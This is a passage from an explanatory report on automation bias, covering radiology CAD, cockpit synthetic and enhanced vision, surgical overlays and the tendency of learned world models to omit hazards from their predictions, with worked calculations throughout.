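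Eye-tracking gave some indication of why. On the missed cancers, the clinicians' gaze settled on fewer points when they had the AI (0.44 fixations a second, down from 0.47). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers interpret this as reduced search effort. But a 6% fall in fixations seems too small to explain a 32-percentage-point fall in cancers recalled.

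Alberdi and colleagues had suggested another mechanism that may also be at work. A clinician notices something suspicious, sees that the computer has not marked it, and decides that it is harmless. Similarly, an attendant could glimpse the chair as a dark shape on the road, find nothing on the screen, and conclude that it must be a shadow. Getting people to look up would not prevent this error.

The round without AI always came first, so other changes between the rounds may have contributed. With AI, the clinicians also recalled fewer of the healthy women whose images the AI had wrongly marked. A general reluctance to recall in the second round would produce both results. Still, the effects were large and in the same direction in two experiments with different designs and very different technology.

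Averages can hide this harm. In the trial that preceded the 2004 study, 50 clinicians examined 180 cases with and without CAD, and it made no significant difference overall. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data. For the 44 less discriminating clinicians, CAD raised the share of the 45 easier cancers that they recalled by 1.6 percentage points. For the six best clinicians, it lowered the share of the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points. That is a gain of about 32 correct decisions in one group and a loss of about 13 in the other:

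44 × 45 × 0.016 ≈ 32
6 × 15 × 0.145 ≈ 13

The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers drew the group boundaries after seeing the data, and because six people is a very small number. But the pattern is worrying for anyone who relies on their best reviewers to catch what a system misses.

### A wrong aid compared with no aid

In medicine, other experiments have found the same combination of benefit and harm. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed drugs with correct computer support, incorrect support or none. In the simplest scenarios, correct support reduced the number of prescribing errors they overlooked by 38.3% compared with no support, while incorrect support increased it by 33.3%. If those effects stayed constant, the support could be wrong in a share w of cases before it did more harm than good:

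38.3 × (1 − w) = 33.3 × w, so w ≈ 53%

An aid can therefore be wrong very often and still reduce omissions on average. That is a good reason to have the aid, but it doesn't show that the person using it will notice what it misses.

A study of capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a tiny camera, shows how little a person may add to what an AI flags. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, clinicians missed 1.2% of 1,550 lesions with AI and 13.6% without it. But while using the AI, they recorded no lesions that it hadn't flagged.

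People sometimes correct an aid's misses. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* counted 86 instances in which at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with an AI system. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, and 52 of those were misses by the AI. This count leaves out misses that most of the radiologists accepted, so it doesn't show how often radiologists catch the AI's misses.

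The kind of error an aid tends to make also affects how people use it. Researchers use "compliance" for acting on a warning and "reliance" for taking no action when there is no warning. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. One version tended to miss conflicts and the other to give false alarms. People adjusted sensibly to these errors, complying more with the aid that missed conflicts and relying more on the silence of the one that gave false alarms.

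Trust fell by a similar amount with both versions, so asking reviewers how much they trust a preview may not reveal whether they check the road when the preview is empty. The researchers also made misses and false alarms equally noticeable, but on a real preview misses are harder to notice, so a reviewer may have little chance to learn how often misses happen.

Driving simulators can recreate a missed hazard safely. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), an automated car repeatedly overtook other traffic on a two-lane road. The researchers simulated a failure to detect a motorcyclist by steering the car across the motorcyclist's path, so that the two would collide unless the participant intervened. This tests whether drivers notice the hazard and the car's dangerous movement. To measure the effect of an empty preview, researchers could run the same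 scenario with a screen that omits the motorcyclist and with no screen.

### Bias or reasonable reliance

The attendant can't watch everything, so it is sensible to look elsewhere when the screen is nearly always right. Researchers disagree about whether omission errors show a fault in people's judgement or are an expected drawback of using a good aid.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) gave an influential explanation based on attention in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. When several tasks compete for attention, people give less of it to one that automation seems to be handling well. They may stop looking at the raw information, or look at it without taking it in. On this account, complacency and automation bias overlap and affect experts as well as beginners. The explanation fits Skitka's students, who missed events on gauges right in front of them while doing a demanding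 joystick task.

Objections to the idea of complacency are older than that account. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe several in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* Moray objected that the term blames operators for problems that often lie in the tool's design. Wickens and Dixon argued that operators can know an aid is unreliable and still choose to depend on it to save their attention for other work.

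Alberdi and colleagues added that a perfectly rational person would make some omission errors. Many CAD systems mark so many harmless spots that an unmarked image is good evidence of health, so clinicians learn to search such images less. Clinics can also handle only a limited number of recalls. If CAD leads clinicians to recall more women, they may require stronger evidence before recalling a woman whose image is unmarked. They would then miss some cancers they would have caught without CAD, though they might miss fewer in total.

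Results from screening support part of this argument. In the randomised MASAI trial, screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, without more false alarms, according to epocrates. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and were more accurate. Looking less at the rest of the breast is efficient when the AI has marked the right area, but dangerous when the AI has missed a cancer there.

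Whether a person should look depends on the stakes as well as the aid's reliability. Let q be the chance that a clear preview hides a hazard, d the chance that a look at the road reveals it in time, L the harm it would otherwise cause, and c the cost of looking. Looking is worthwhile when

q × d × L > c

Suppose d is 0.5. The shuttle's q was 0.1% in normal light and 0.8% in glare, so a look is worthwhile in normal light only if the harm is more than 2,000 times as bad as the effort of looking, and in glare only if it is more than 250 times as bad. A crash is far worse than the effort of 2,000 glances, so the attendant should keep looking in both conditions. Someone using a spelling checker can reasonably skip the second look.

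By this standard, reliance is a bias when it does not respond to the chance of a miss or to the harm a miss would do. Skitka's students do badly by that measure. Glancing at the gauges took them very little effort, and skipping glances did not improve their tracking, so it is hard to describe their reliance as a sensible use of limited attention.

The mammography result is more ambiguous. In the earlier trial's image sets, 8% to 25% of the unmarked cases were cancers. In the new set the figure was 33%, and nobody told the clinicians that CAD had become much less sensitive. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, though the proportion had roughly doubled. Their habits may have been reasonable for the system they knew, but they did not notice that those habits no longer suited the new cases.

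### Thousands of correct previews

Reviewers of a mature system will see far fewer errors than the people in these experiments did. Skitka's aid failed to announce 6% of events, and Taib's AI missed 35% of the cancers. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, acknowledged that previous drone experiments used unrealistically high error rates of around 30%. Each error is probably harder to catch when errors are rarer. Wolfe, a Harvard professor cited in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that people searching medical images miss a larger share of cases when a disease is rarer.

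A long run of correct previews is also weaker evidence than it feels. If a reviewer has seen n previews without a single miss, the true rate of misses could still plausibly be as high as about

3 / n

After 3,000 clear previews that all seemed correct, the reviewer still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a miss rate as high as one in 1,000, which at 200 previews a day would be one miss every five days. This calculation assumes that the reviewer finds out about every miss, but if the shuttle passes half a metre from an undetected chair while the attendant is looking at the screen, the preview will seem to have been correct.

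The system may change as well. In an editorial that Hall describes, Clauser warns that a software update can alter an AI's performance without experienced radiologists noticing, and recommends regular local testing. A reviewer's confidence in a plan preview may likewise no longer be justified after an update.

Changing the order of work offers some protection. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's output. An attendant could likewise check the road before looking at the screen. The advice is sound but not sufficient. Clinicians in the CAD trial had similar instructions, and Alberdi and colleagues warn that such rules can add time pressure and won't stop people from dismissing what they saw if the computer then flags nothing.

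Ordinary records won't show whether any of this is working, because a reviewer who provides no protection can have almost the same accuracy as one who catches most omissions. Suppose that 5 of 10,000 previews omit a hazard. A reviewer who approves everything makes the right decision 99.95% of the time. One who catches four of the five and never objects wrongly is right 99.99% of the time.

A more informative test is to replay recorded scenes with a real hazard removed from the preview but left in the camera image, mixed with normal scenes, without telling the reviewer which are tests. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted omissions, their true detection rate is probably between 36% and 81%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. Frequent tests would also make omissions common enough that reviewers keep looking for them, although a reviewer who does well in a week with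 many planted omissions may do worse in a month with none.

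## Raw sensor views beside the rendered scene

The shuttle's front camera probably recorded the kitchen chair as a few pale lines against the road. If the designers show that camera image beside the rendered scene, the attendant can see the chair even though the object list omits it. An infrared image, a cloud of unfiltered laser points or the view through the windscreen could also show it. All of these bypass detection and classification, so a low score or a missing class can't remove the chair from them.

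A raw view still has its sensor's blind spots, such as the space behind a parked van or a stretch of road washed out by a low sun. Looking through the windscreen avoids a dirty lens or a frozen video feed, but the van blocks that view too.

The attendant also has to compare the camera image with the rendered scene. The shuttle brakes for most obstacles by itself, so a chair in the camera image is a reason to intervene only if it is missing from the rendered scene. To find such an omission, the attendant has to start with the camera image rather than the boxes in the rendered scene.

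There may be little time for this. Suppose the attendant can recognise the chair from a distance D of 50 metres, the shuttle brakes at a = 7 m/s², and the attendant needs r = 1 second to react. At speed v, the time left for noticing the chair is

W = (D − v² / 2a) / v − r

At 50 km/h, W is about 1.6 seconds. An attendant who checks the camera image once every five seconds has about a 32% chance of looking during that time. At 30 km/h, W is 4.4 seconds and the chance rises to 88%. Slowing down therefore makes a raw view much more useful, provided the attendant looks at it and recognises what it shows.

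### Ten pilots who flew through a tower

A cockpit window is also a raw view. In a NASA-funded experiment, Alexander and colleagues tested what pilots do when the window shows an obstacle but the display does not. They recruited 24 flight instructors who averaged 982 flying hours. The simulator projected mountains from Yosemite National Park onto three large screens covering about 180 degrees around the cockpit.

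Each pilot flew six low-level approaches by following a tunnel of green boxes on the main flight display. A navigation display beside it used one of three formats: a map with a side view of the terrain, a three-dimensional picture, or a three-dimensional picture with a side view. Sometimes the simulation froze, and the pilots had to point to where the nearest aircraft would be in the outside scene. They had to work this out from the display, because the researchers had set the visibility too low for them to see other aircraft through the window.

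On the fifth flight, the tunnel led through a communications tower. The tower was visible outside but absent from the navigation display, and nobody had warned the pilots that this could happen. Fourteen pilots avoided the tower and ten flew through it. Four of the ten remarked on it as they flew through. The other six never mentioned it, and the researchers infer that they may not have noticed it.

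| Navigation display | Flew through the tower | Commented on it | Said nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map with side view | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Three-dimensional picture | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Three-dimensional picture with side view | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers suggest that the three-dimensional picture was hard to interpret and left pilots less attention for the window. That is plausible, but each pilot could meet the surprise only once, and the order in which the researchers assigned the formats implies that only about eight pilots met it with each format. The difference therefore depends on a few pilots, and the researchers considered the numbers too small for formal statistics. The overall rate was 42%, but with only 24 pilots, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 63%.

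The experiment also had no group without the displays, so it can't show how many pilots would have hit the tower anyway. The design may have discouraged looking out, since after the first practice trial the window never showed the aircraft that the pilots had to locate. The tunnel led toward the tower, so some pilots may have noticed the tower and followed the guidance anyway. The four who commented had the information they needed and still did not turn away, though some of them may not have taken the tower seriously because flying through a simulated one is harmless.

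In their second experiment, the hazard was in the database. Twelve airline pilots flew in poor visibility along paths that led towards high ground, and all of them avoided it. On the approach, pilots with conventional displays recognised the danger an average of 62 seconds before they would have hit the ground. Those with a synthetic picture of the terrain and a rotatable map recognised it 342 seconds before. Only two pilots flew each combination, but the gap is large. This kind of display can warn pilots of high ground minutes earlier if the terrain is in the database.

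### What pilots miss with and without a projected path

*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) provides the missing comparison group. It pooled 25 simulator studies in which pilots met something unexpected, such as an aircraft on the runway or a radio tower near their path. Some of the pilots had a "highway in the sky", a projected flight path like Alexander's tunnel.

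When the first surprise of the experiment was an event outside the aircraft, pilots missed it 55% of the time with the projected path and 33% without it. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a companion paper by Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), counts all outside events, including those that came after an earlier surprise. Pilots missed 45% of these with the projected path and 22% without it.

Both comparisons show a gap of more than 20 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers added up the missed events and the total events across studies, and the pilots with and without the display often came from different experiments, with different hazards and perhaps different levels of experience. The pooled studies also include work by Alexander and Wickens, so the evidence is not fully independent of the tower experiment. Many of the studies tested pilots flying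 alone, and a second crew member might have caught more of the events.

Even without a projected path competing for their attention, pilots missed 33% of the surprising events outside. A window can show an unmapped tower that a picture drawn from the map would leave out, but pilots can't be relied on to notice it.

Expectation strongly affects what pilots notice. They missed 50% of outside events that came as a complete surprise, but only 23% of later ones. The gap may be partly because more of the surprised pilots had a projected path, but it still supports Hooey and colleagues' recommendation that airlines remind pilots of hazards they could meet, such as runways where vehicles often stray into the path of aircraft. Similarly, an attendant who has heard that the shuttle sometimes fails to detect furniture is more likely to notice a chair.

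Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, uses "attentional tunnelling" for the way a compelling display can hold a person's attention at the expense of other tasks. But pilots shown a projected path can notice some changes more often. Iani and Wickens, in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, had 40 pilots fly approaches during which a storm on the navigation display changed direction. Among pilots who saw their path drawn as a tunnel, 60% noticed the change, compared with 20% of those who followed written headings and altitudes. The tunnel made flying much easier, with an average error of 15 metres instead of 203, and this may have freed attention for the rest of the screen.

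The display showed the storm but not the tower, which was visible only outside. These results suggest that a good display draws attention to the screen in general, which helps people notice hazards the model contains but makes them less likely to notice those it omits.

### Enhanced vision and synthetic vision

Aviation has separate names for raw and rendered pictures of the outside world. Bailey, Kramer and Prinzel explain in *Crew and Display Concepts Evaluation for Synthetic / Enhanced Vision Systems* that enhanced vision is a live image from a sensor, such as an infrared camera, while synthetic vision is a picture drawn from a database. Either can appear on a head-up display, a transparent screen between the pilot and the windscreen.

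US regulators have treated enhanced and synthetic vision differently. On an instrument approach, a pilot may descend only to a published height without seeing the runway or its lights. Kramer, Bailey and Prinzel, in *Commercial Flight Crew Decision-Making during Low-Visibility Approach Operations*, describe a 2004 rule change that let pilots go below that height on many approaches if an approved enhanced vision system on a head-up display showed the required lights or markings. By 100 feet above the runway, however, they had to see the runway without the system. The rules did not give pilots using synthetic vision the same permission at the time.

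Bayes' rule shows why the distinction is sensible. A synthetic picture draws a runway wherever the database and the computed position place one. If the computed position is wrong, the picture still contains a runway, so

P(runway in picture | on course) / P(runway in picture | off course) = 1 / 1 = 1

Seeing the runway in the rendered scene gives the pilot no evidence about whether the aircraft is on course. But suppose an infrared camera shows runway lights straight ahead on 90% of approaches that are on course and 1% of those that are off course. Seeing the lights there is then 90 times as likely when the aircraft is on course, which makes them strong evidence that it is.

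Synthetic vision is useful partly because infrared cameras can't see through some cloud and rain. *Design Considerations for Attitude State Awareness*, by Ellis, Prinzel and colleagues, cites a safety team's review of 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost control. In 17 of them, darkness or weather had left the crew without outside visual references. The team recommended synthetic vision or an equivalent to help pilots keep track of which way up they are. A tower missing from the rendered scene matters little for that purpose.

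Kramer and colleagues had twelve two-person crews fly simulated approaches to Reno, Nevada, some with infrared images alone and some with a mixture of infrared and synthetic images. On certain approaches, they shifted the computed position sideways by 15 or 23 metres. Crews remarked on the smaller error in 15 of 24 cases and the larger one in 19 of 24, usually because the guidance symbol pointed to one side of the runway in the infrared image. All crews corrected their course and landed near the centreline. A raw image under the rendered symbols thus made a misplaced object fairly easy to notice.

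The crews also flew 48 approaches on which the infrared image showed the runway clearly but fog hid it from the naked eye until they were below 100 feet. The rules required them to abandon the landing, but they landed on six of the approaches. On five of those, a crew member announced seeing the runway lights when the aircraft was between 120 and 60 feet up. The researchers concluded that the calls above 80 feet were either mistaken or referred to lights in the infrared image. When a sensor image lies directly over the window, a pilot can lose track of whether they are looking at the image or the view outside.

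### Raw images on demand

*Evaluation of Alternate Concepts for Synthetic Vision Flight Displays* (Parrish, Busquets and colleagues, 2003) describes a NASA experiment in which 12 pilots flew simulated landings in 1994. Each pilot could press a trigger to switch a small raw sensor image on or off in the middle of a larger scene. The image was only 40 pixels by 26, but it showed the real runway and anything large on it.

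The larger scene was a realistic view in thick fog in one condition and a synthetic picture of a clear day in another. On one approach in each condition, a fuel truck was parked where the aircraft should touch down. The truck appeared in the sensor image but not in the synthetic picture, and in the realistic view the fog hid it until the aircraft was about 200 metres away. One of the 12 pilots missed the truck in the foggy scene, and three missed it in the synthetic scene.

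On other approaches, a navigation error moved the synthetic runway onto a taxiway or a parking area, while the sensor image still showed the real runway in the correct place. In four of 24 such approaches, pilots tried to land on the false runway. Three of them apparently never noticed a problem, and the fourth had reported one but continued anyway. No pilot tried to land in the wrong place in the foggy scene.

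The numbers are small, but the failures are striking because the procedure required pilots to confirm that the sensor image showed the runway before descending below 200 feet, so they must have switched it on. Several said the synthetic runway was so compelling that it was easy to ignore the sensor image. In fog, pilots can at least tell that something is missing, which gives them a reason to use the sensor.

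A third version added automatic warnings of obstacles and misplaced runways, and pilots using it missed nothing. But the researchers had programmed the warnings to be correct every time, so the result shows that pilots respond well to accurate warnings, not that a real detector would have found the truck.

### Overlays that cover the hazard

An overlay places the rendered symbols directly on the raw image or the window, so the reviewer doesn't have to look back and forth. This helped the crews at Reno notice a misplaced runway, but it was much less useful when the hazard was a vehicle that the rendered scene omitted.

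Kramer and colleagues parked a baggage cart near the point where the aircraft would land. The infrared image showed it, but 11 of the 12 crews landed without noticing it. The remaining crew saw it through the window. On a later approach, the researchers put a fire engine in the same place. All 12 crews saw it, 11 through the window and only one on a display, and all abandoned the landing.

Part of the problem was resolution. The researchers assumed that a person needs about ten pixels across an object to recognise it. The infrared image had 20 pixels per degree, so the cart had to span half a degree. An object of size s does that at a distance of

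R = s / tan 0.5°

The cart and the vehicle towing it were about 6.1 metres long and 2.1 metres high. Their length spanned ten pixels at about 700 metres, a distance the aircraft would cover in roughly ten seconds at its approach speed of 138 knots. Their height spanned ten pixels at about 245 metres, which the aircraft would cover in roughly three and a half seconds.

The symbols made matters worse. The marker that shows where the aircraft is heading sits over the touchdown point, and in this case it largely covered the vehicle parked there. Overlays in general have this problem, because a planned path covers the part of the image where an unseen obstacle would be most dangerous. A thick green ribbon over the shuttle's camera image, for example, could hide the legs of the chair.

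Surgeons face a similar problem. In operations through the nose, they watch live video from an endoscope, a thin camera inside the patient. In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (2013), Dixon, Daly and colleagues had 32 surgeons and trainees guide an instrument to a target in a cadaver. Seventeen saw the ordinary video, and 15 saw the same video with the anatomy outlined on it. The researchers had placed two unexpected things near the target: a serious surgical complication and a loose screw.

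| | Ordinary video | Video with outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the complication | 7 of 17 | 0 of 15 |
| Noticed the screw | 7 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| Noticed at least one | 12 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| Median distance from the target | 4.1 mm | 2.1 mm |

The researchers assigned participants to the two groups at random, so this is stronger evidence than the tower experiment. The outlines improved accuracy, but the people who had them noticed much less of what was clearly visible in the video. Both groups had the raw view throughout, so including a raw image in a display doesn't ensure that people examine it.

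The effect may depend on the task. A later experiment that varied both the overlay and the participants' mental workload found a significant effect only for workload. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) also urge caution about the cause. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, they reviewed 14 medical articles on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else. They concluded that most of the articles could not separate it from other reasons for missing things. For example, once a participant has noticed one strange object, the next is no longer entirely unexpected.

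How to prevent screws from being left inside patients depends on which mechanism is responsible. Hults and colleagues found little evidence that people who do well on attention tests are better at noticing truly unexpected objects, so choosing more attentive reviewers may not help much. They suggest adding a reviewer with different goals or expectations, to whom the object might be relevant. In the shuttle, one attendant could follow the planned route while the other looked only for objects in the road.

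### Two pictures side by side

Separate pictures keep symbols off the raw image, but the reviewer has to look back and forth between them and match their contents. In ordinary surgical navigation, the endoscope video and the navigation picture usually appear on separate monitors, so the surgeon has to concentrate on one or the other, according to Health Data Management's *Adding AR derived from images aids surgeons in endonasal procedures*.

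The pilots monitoring the approaches to Reno had a separate screen that showed the infrared image in finer shades than the head-up display, sometimes without any symbols. The vehicles stood out much better on it. But the vehicles became large enough to recognise only below 200 feet, where those pilots had their heads up at least 86% of the time. They had good reason to look up, since the monitoring pilot spotted the fire engine in eight of the 12 crews that saw it, seven times through the window. The researchers suggest letting pilots zoom in on the runway earlier in the approach.

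| Design | What the reviewer must do | How they can miss the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| On demand | Decide to call up the raw image, examine it, and act on a conflict | The rendered scene gives them no reason to look, or they discount the raw image |
| Overlaid | Look past the symbols and notice what has none | A symbol covers the hazard or holds their attention |
| Side by side | Move their eyes between two pictures and match them | They are looking at the other picture, or out of the window |

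None of the experiments compared all three designs with the same hazard, so they don't provide a ranking. For a system that moves quickly, an overlay seems best for finding objects displayed in the wrong place, because the viewer can quickly see the gap between a symbol and the real object. An unobstructed view, with a person whose main job is to watch it, seems more promising for finding hazards the system missed. Hooey and colleagues similarly suggest that when one airline pilot uses a head-up display or a projected path, the other should keep looking outside.

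Laser points may allow a better compromise in cars. If a screen drew the unfiltered points as grey dots and the recognised objects as boxes, the kitchen chair would appear as a cluster of dots with no box around it. The attendant could look for that pattern in one picture instead of comparing two. Bushes and kerbs would also produce dots without boxes, so the screen might have to show only the dots in the planned path. A chair that returned just a few points could still be hard to see.

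Waymo's designers moved in the opposite direction when they replaced the points on other cars with solid rectangles. They were concerned with whether passengers would trust the vehicle, which is a different question from whether anyone would spot a missing object. Experiments on the second question seem much scarcer for cars and robots than for cockpits. Researchers could fill the gap by running the planted-omission test described earlier on each of the three designs.

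Plans for robot arms are easier to review because the reviewer can often take as long as necessary. If a MoveIt user has a camera image of the bench beside the simulated motion, they can check that each object in the image is also in the planning scene before pressing "Execute". They would then notice a toolbox that nobody had added to the scene.

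## What learned world models leave out of predicted consequences

A MoveIt user can compare the planning scene with a camera image object by object, because the scene is a list. A learned world model instead has a latent state made of numbers that get their meaning from training, so a reviewer can usually judge the model only by the futures it predicts.

The model encodes an observation, rolls the latent state forward through the plan, and decodes or scores the result. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) points out that an error in an early stage carries through the later ones and grows. If the encoder leaves a ball out of the latent state, the decoder can't recover it, and any ball in the predicted image is a guess based on the training data.

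### Small objects and average errors

Many learned models practise by reconstructing images. The training program compares each reconstructed pixel ô with the original pixel o and reduces the average squared error over all N pixels:

L = (1/N) Σ (o − ô)²

Averaging the squared error over all pixels gives little weight to small objects. Suppose a 64 by 64 pixel image, with brightness from 0 to 1, shows a white ball three pixels wide on a black background. Leaving out the ball adds 9 / 4,096 ≈ 0.0022 to the average. Getting every pixel's brightness wrong by 0.05, which a person would barely notice, adds 0.0025. Correcting the faint error everywhere therefore reduces the average slightly more than restoring the ball does.

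In *Dreaming*, Okada and Taniguchi (2020) describe five simulated robot tasks in which the model lost small or thin objects that the robot needed. They call this problem "object vanishing". *MuDreamer* (2024) reports the same problem when the background contains distractions, especially for small objects such as the ball in a cup-and-ball task.

A reviewer could catch some of these losses by comparing the model's reconstruction of the present moment with the camera image, but later frames have no camera image yet. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) shows a 64-step prediction of a robot arm moving an object to a basket. In one version of the model, the object is missing from steps 28 to 40, while the arm is carrying it, and reappears only in the basket. A reviewer who checked only the first and last frames would miss the error.

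One remedy is to give important pixels more weight in training. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) finds these pixels by masking parts of the image and checking whether the controller's action changes. This should help with objects the controller already responds to, but a hazard it has always ignored would get no extra weight.

### When a model has only to predict itself

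Other models never reconstruct images. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, the encoder and the prediction function P train together to make the predicted latent state match the next encoded one:

L = ‖P(z, a) − z′‖²

The encoder produces both z and z′, so it could reduce this error to zero by giving every image the same latent state. Designers prevent that with a second term that keeps the latent states spread out. But neither term specifies which facts about the world the latent state must keep.

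Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that such a model can reach the minimum of its training objective while discarding everything a controller needs to prevent a disaster. A small example shows how. Suppose a machine has two variables, and x₁ is how far a balanced pole leans:

x₁′ = 1.2x₁ + a
x₂′ = 0.5x₂ + a

Without control, x₁ grows by 20% at every step and x₂ halves. An encoder that keeps only x₂ sets z = x₂, and the rule z′ = 0.5z + a predicts the next latent state perfectly. Because x₂ varies, the latent states can also be as spread out as the second term requires. As in the earlier example of a hidden quantity, the danger can grow without any prediction error. With no action, a lean of 0.01 reaches about 2.4 after 30 steps.

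The proof shows that the training objective permits this loss, but not that training always causes it. Toso and colleagues also trained models on images of a simulated cart that balances a pole. A simple linear controller built on the standard models failed in all ten trials, but planners that searched over sequences of actions succeeded at least nine times out of ten with the same models. The latent states must therefore have kept some useful information about the pole.

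The researchers address this by making the model infer the actions from the latent states at the start and end of a sequence. The encoder then has to keep whatever the actions change, and with this addition the linear controller succeeded every time. The guarantee covers only what the actions can affect, so the encoder may still leave out the many hazards that move on their own, such as another driver's car.

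In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) measured which features of simple computer games models retain under different training methods. They froze each trained model, then trained a second network, called a probe, to read these features from the model's latent state. An error of 0 means the probe recovers a feature perfectly, and an error of 1 means it does no better than guessing the average. The table gives the errors for Pong.

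| Training method | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random network) | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| Latent prediction, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| Latent prediction, tuned settings | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Latent prediction and recovering actions | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The latent state had enough room for the ball, since it had 192 numbers and the game needs only six, leaving aside speeds. The probe could locate the ball fairly well from an untrained network, but training with the default settings erased that information. The method that recovers actions kept the bats, which the player controls, but lost the ball the player has to hit.

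Tuning the settings fixed most of this in Pong but not in a second game, where a dinosaur must jump over a cactus. In that game, the tuned latent-prediction model represented the sky and the row of hearts almost perfectly (errors of 0.012 and 0.011) but lost the cactus (0.990). MotionJEPA, which adds a training term for what changes between frames, represented the cactus with an error of 0.011. But that error rose to 0.243 after five predicted steps, so a hazard the model represents well now may still appear in the wrong place in the preview.

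Slow features such as the score are easy to predict, which helps to explain why these models favour them. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested an unpredictable feature, a patch in the corner of a small image that switched at random and determined the correct action. A probe could read the patch from a JEPA's latent state 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Enlarging the latent state from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised this to only 56%. A model that reconstructed images kept the patch perfectly, but the patch filled a sixteenth of the image, far more than the ball in the earlier calculation.

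Pendharkar also trained a version to predict rewards, and labelling 2% of the steps was enough to raise the probe's accuracy to 77%. This fix needs few labels, but it only helps with dangers that someone has thought to label.

Does this mean that a JEPA will drop a traffic light, whose next colour it can't predict? Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that it need not. They show that an ideally trained model keeps the set of features S whose present values tell the most about the set's own next values:

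maximise I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁)

The maximum is over all sets of features that fit in the latent state. The light's colour helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will move, so a model that keeps the cyclist gains from keeping the light as well. In experiments with artificial images, a random light became easier to read from the latent state as its effect on the rest of the scene grew. But space in the latent state is limited, and making one pair of images more predictable pushed out another pair that had not changed.

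On this account, a kitchen chair in the road is not an especially hard case if chairs are common in the training data, because a stationary chair is easy to predict. The hazards most likely to be left out are unpredictable ones that nothing else in the scene responds to, such as a loose dog that no other road user has noticed.

Dropping unpredictable detail has benefits too. In simulations with noisy observations, *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) found that predicting latent states could filter out irrelevant noise, and that this mattered more in long plans, where prediction errors accumulate. A model that kept the movement of every leaf would be poorly suited to driving. But the training objective measures whether something is predictable, which is only loosely related to whether it is dangerous.

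### The wax and the rice

In all these cases the images contained the missing feature. When no sensor records a quantity, a different training objective can't recover it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy studied this problem in two experiments with a real robot arm, one about the present and one about the future.

In the first experiment, the robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep it from going above 72°C. Kim and colleagues trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recordings in which a person guided the arm up and down. They then trained a safety filter inside each model. The robot's ordinary instruction was to leave the pan where it was. The filter had to predict that this would cause overheating and replace the instruction with a safe action, which in practice meant lifting the pan.

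The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the filter with only colour images failed to lift it and prevent overheating in 17 of 20.

The colour-only filter did respond to the danger. On average it stepped in at a lower temperature than the infrared filter, though its timing was erratic. It had learned to intervene, but not which action to take. In one recorded lift, its world model wrongly predicted that raising the pan would lead to overheating. Across the test recordings, whenever the two models disagreed about what would happen over the next 16 steps, the colour-only model was wrong more than nine times out of ten, usually because it predicted overheating that didn't occur. A preview that shows danger whatever the robot does can't help a reviewer choose between plans.

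Kim and colleagues call this problem an estimation gap: the current observation does not reveal whether the system is already unsafe. They measured it by the share of the uncertainty about safety that an observation removes. With X for the encoded observation, Y for the safety label and H(P, Q) for a classifier's average error in bits, the lower bound is:

I(Y; X) / H(Y) ≥ 1 − H(P, Q) / H(Y)

The table includes the two figures for wax given earlier and adds figures for the rice task and the combined sensors. The second sensor was an infrared camera for the wax and a touch sensor on the robot's finger for the rice.

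| Observation | Wax | Rice |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 22% | 96% |
| Second sensor | 80% | 22% |
| Both | 85% | 97% |

The researchers then trained a third wax model, which received only colour images but had to predict infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The encoder still captured only about 15% of the information about safety, because training can't supply temperature information that a colour image lacks. The third model had learned that lifting a pan cools it, but it couldn't tell how hot the pan was. Its filter therefore chose the right action but took it earlier than necessary, at widely varying temperatures.

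In the rice experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle, either full of rice or empty, over a plate. More than five visible grains counted as a spill. By the measure in the table, the colour camera has almost no problem here because it can see rice on the plate, but it can't see whether the bottle is full before the rice comes out. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap, meaning that the system can recognise the failure once it happens but can't reliably forecast it from the available observations.

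The experiment consisted of 50 trials with a full bottle and a controller trained to spill it. The colour-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the action sequences that caused one. With touch added, the model made that mistake only once.

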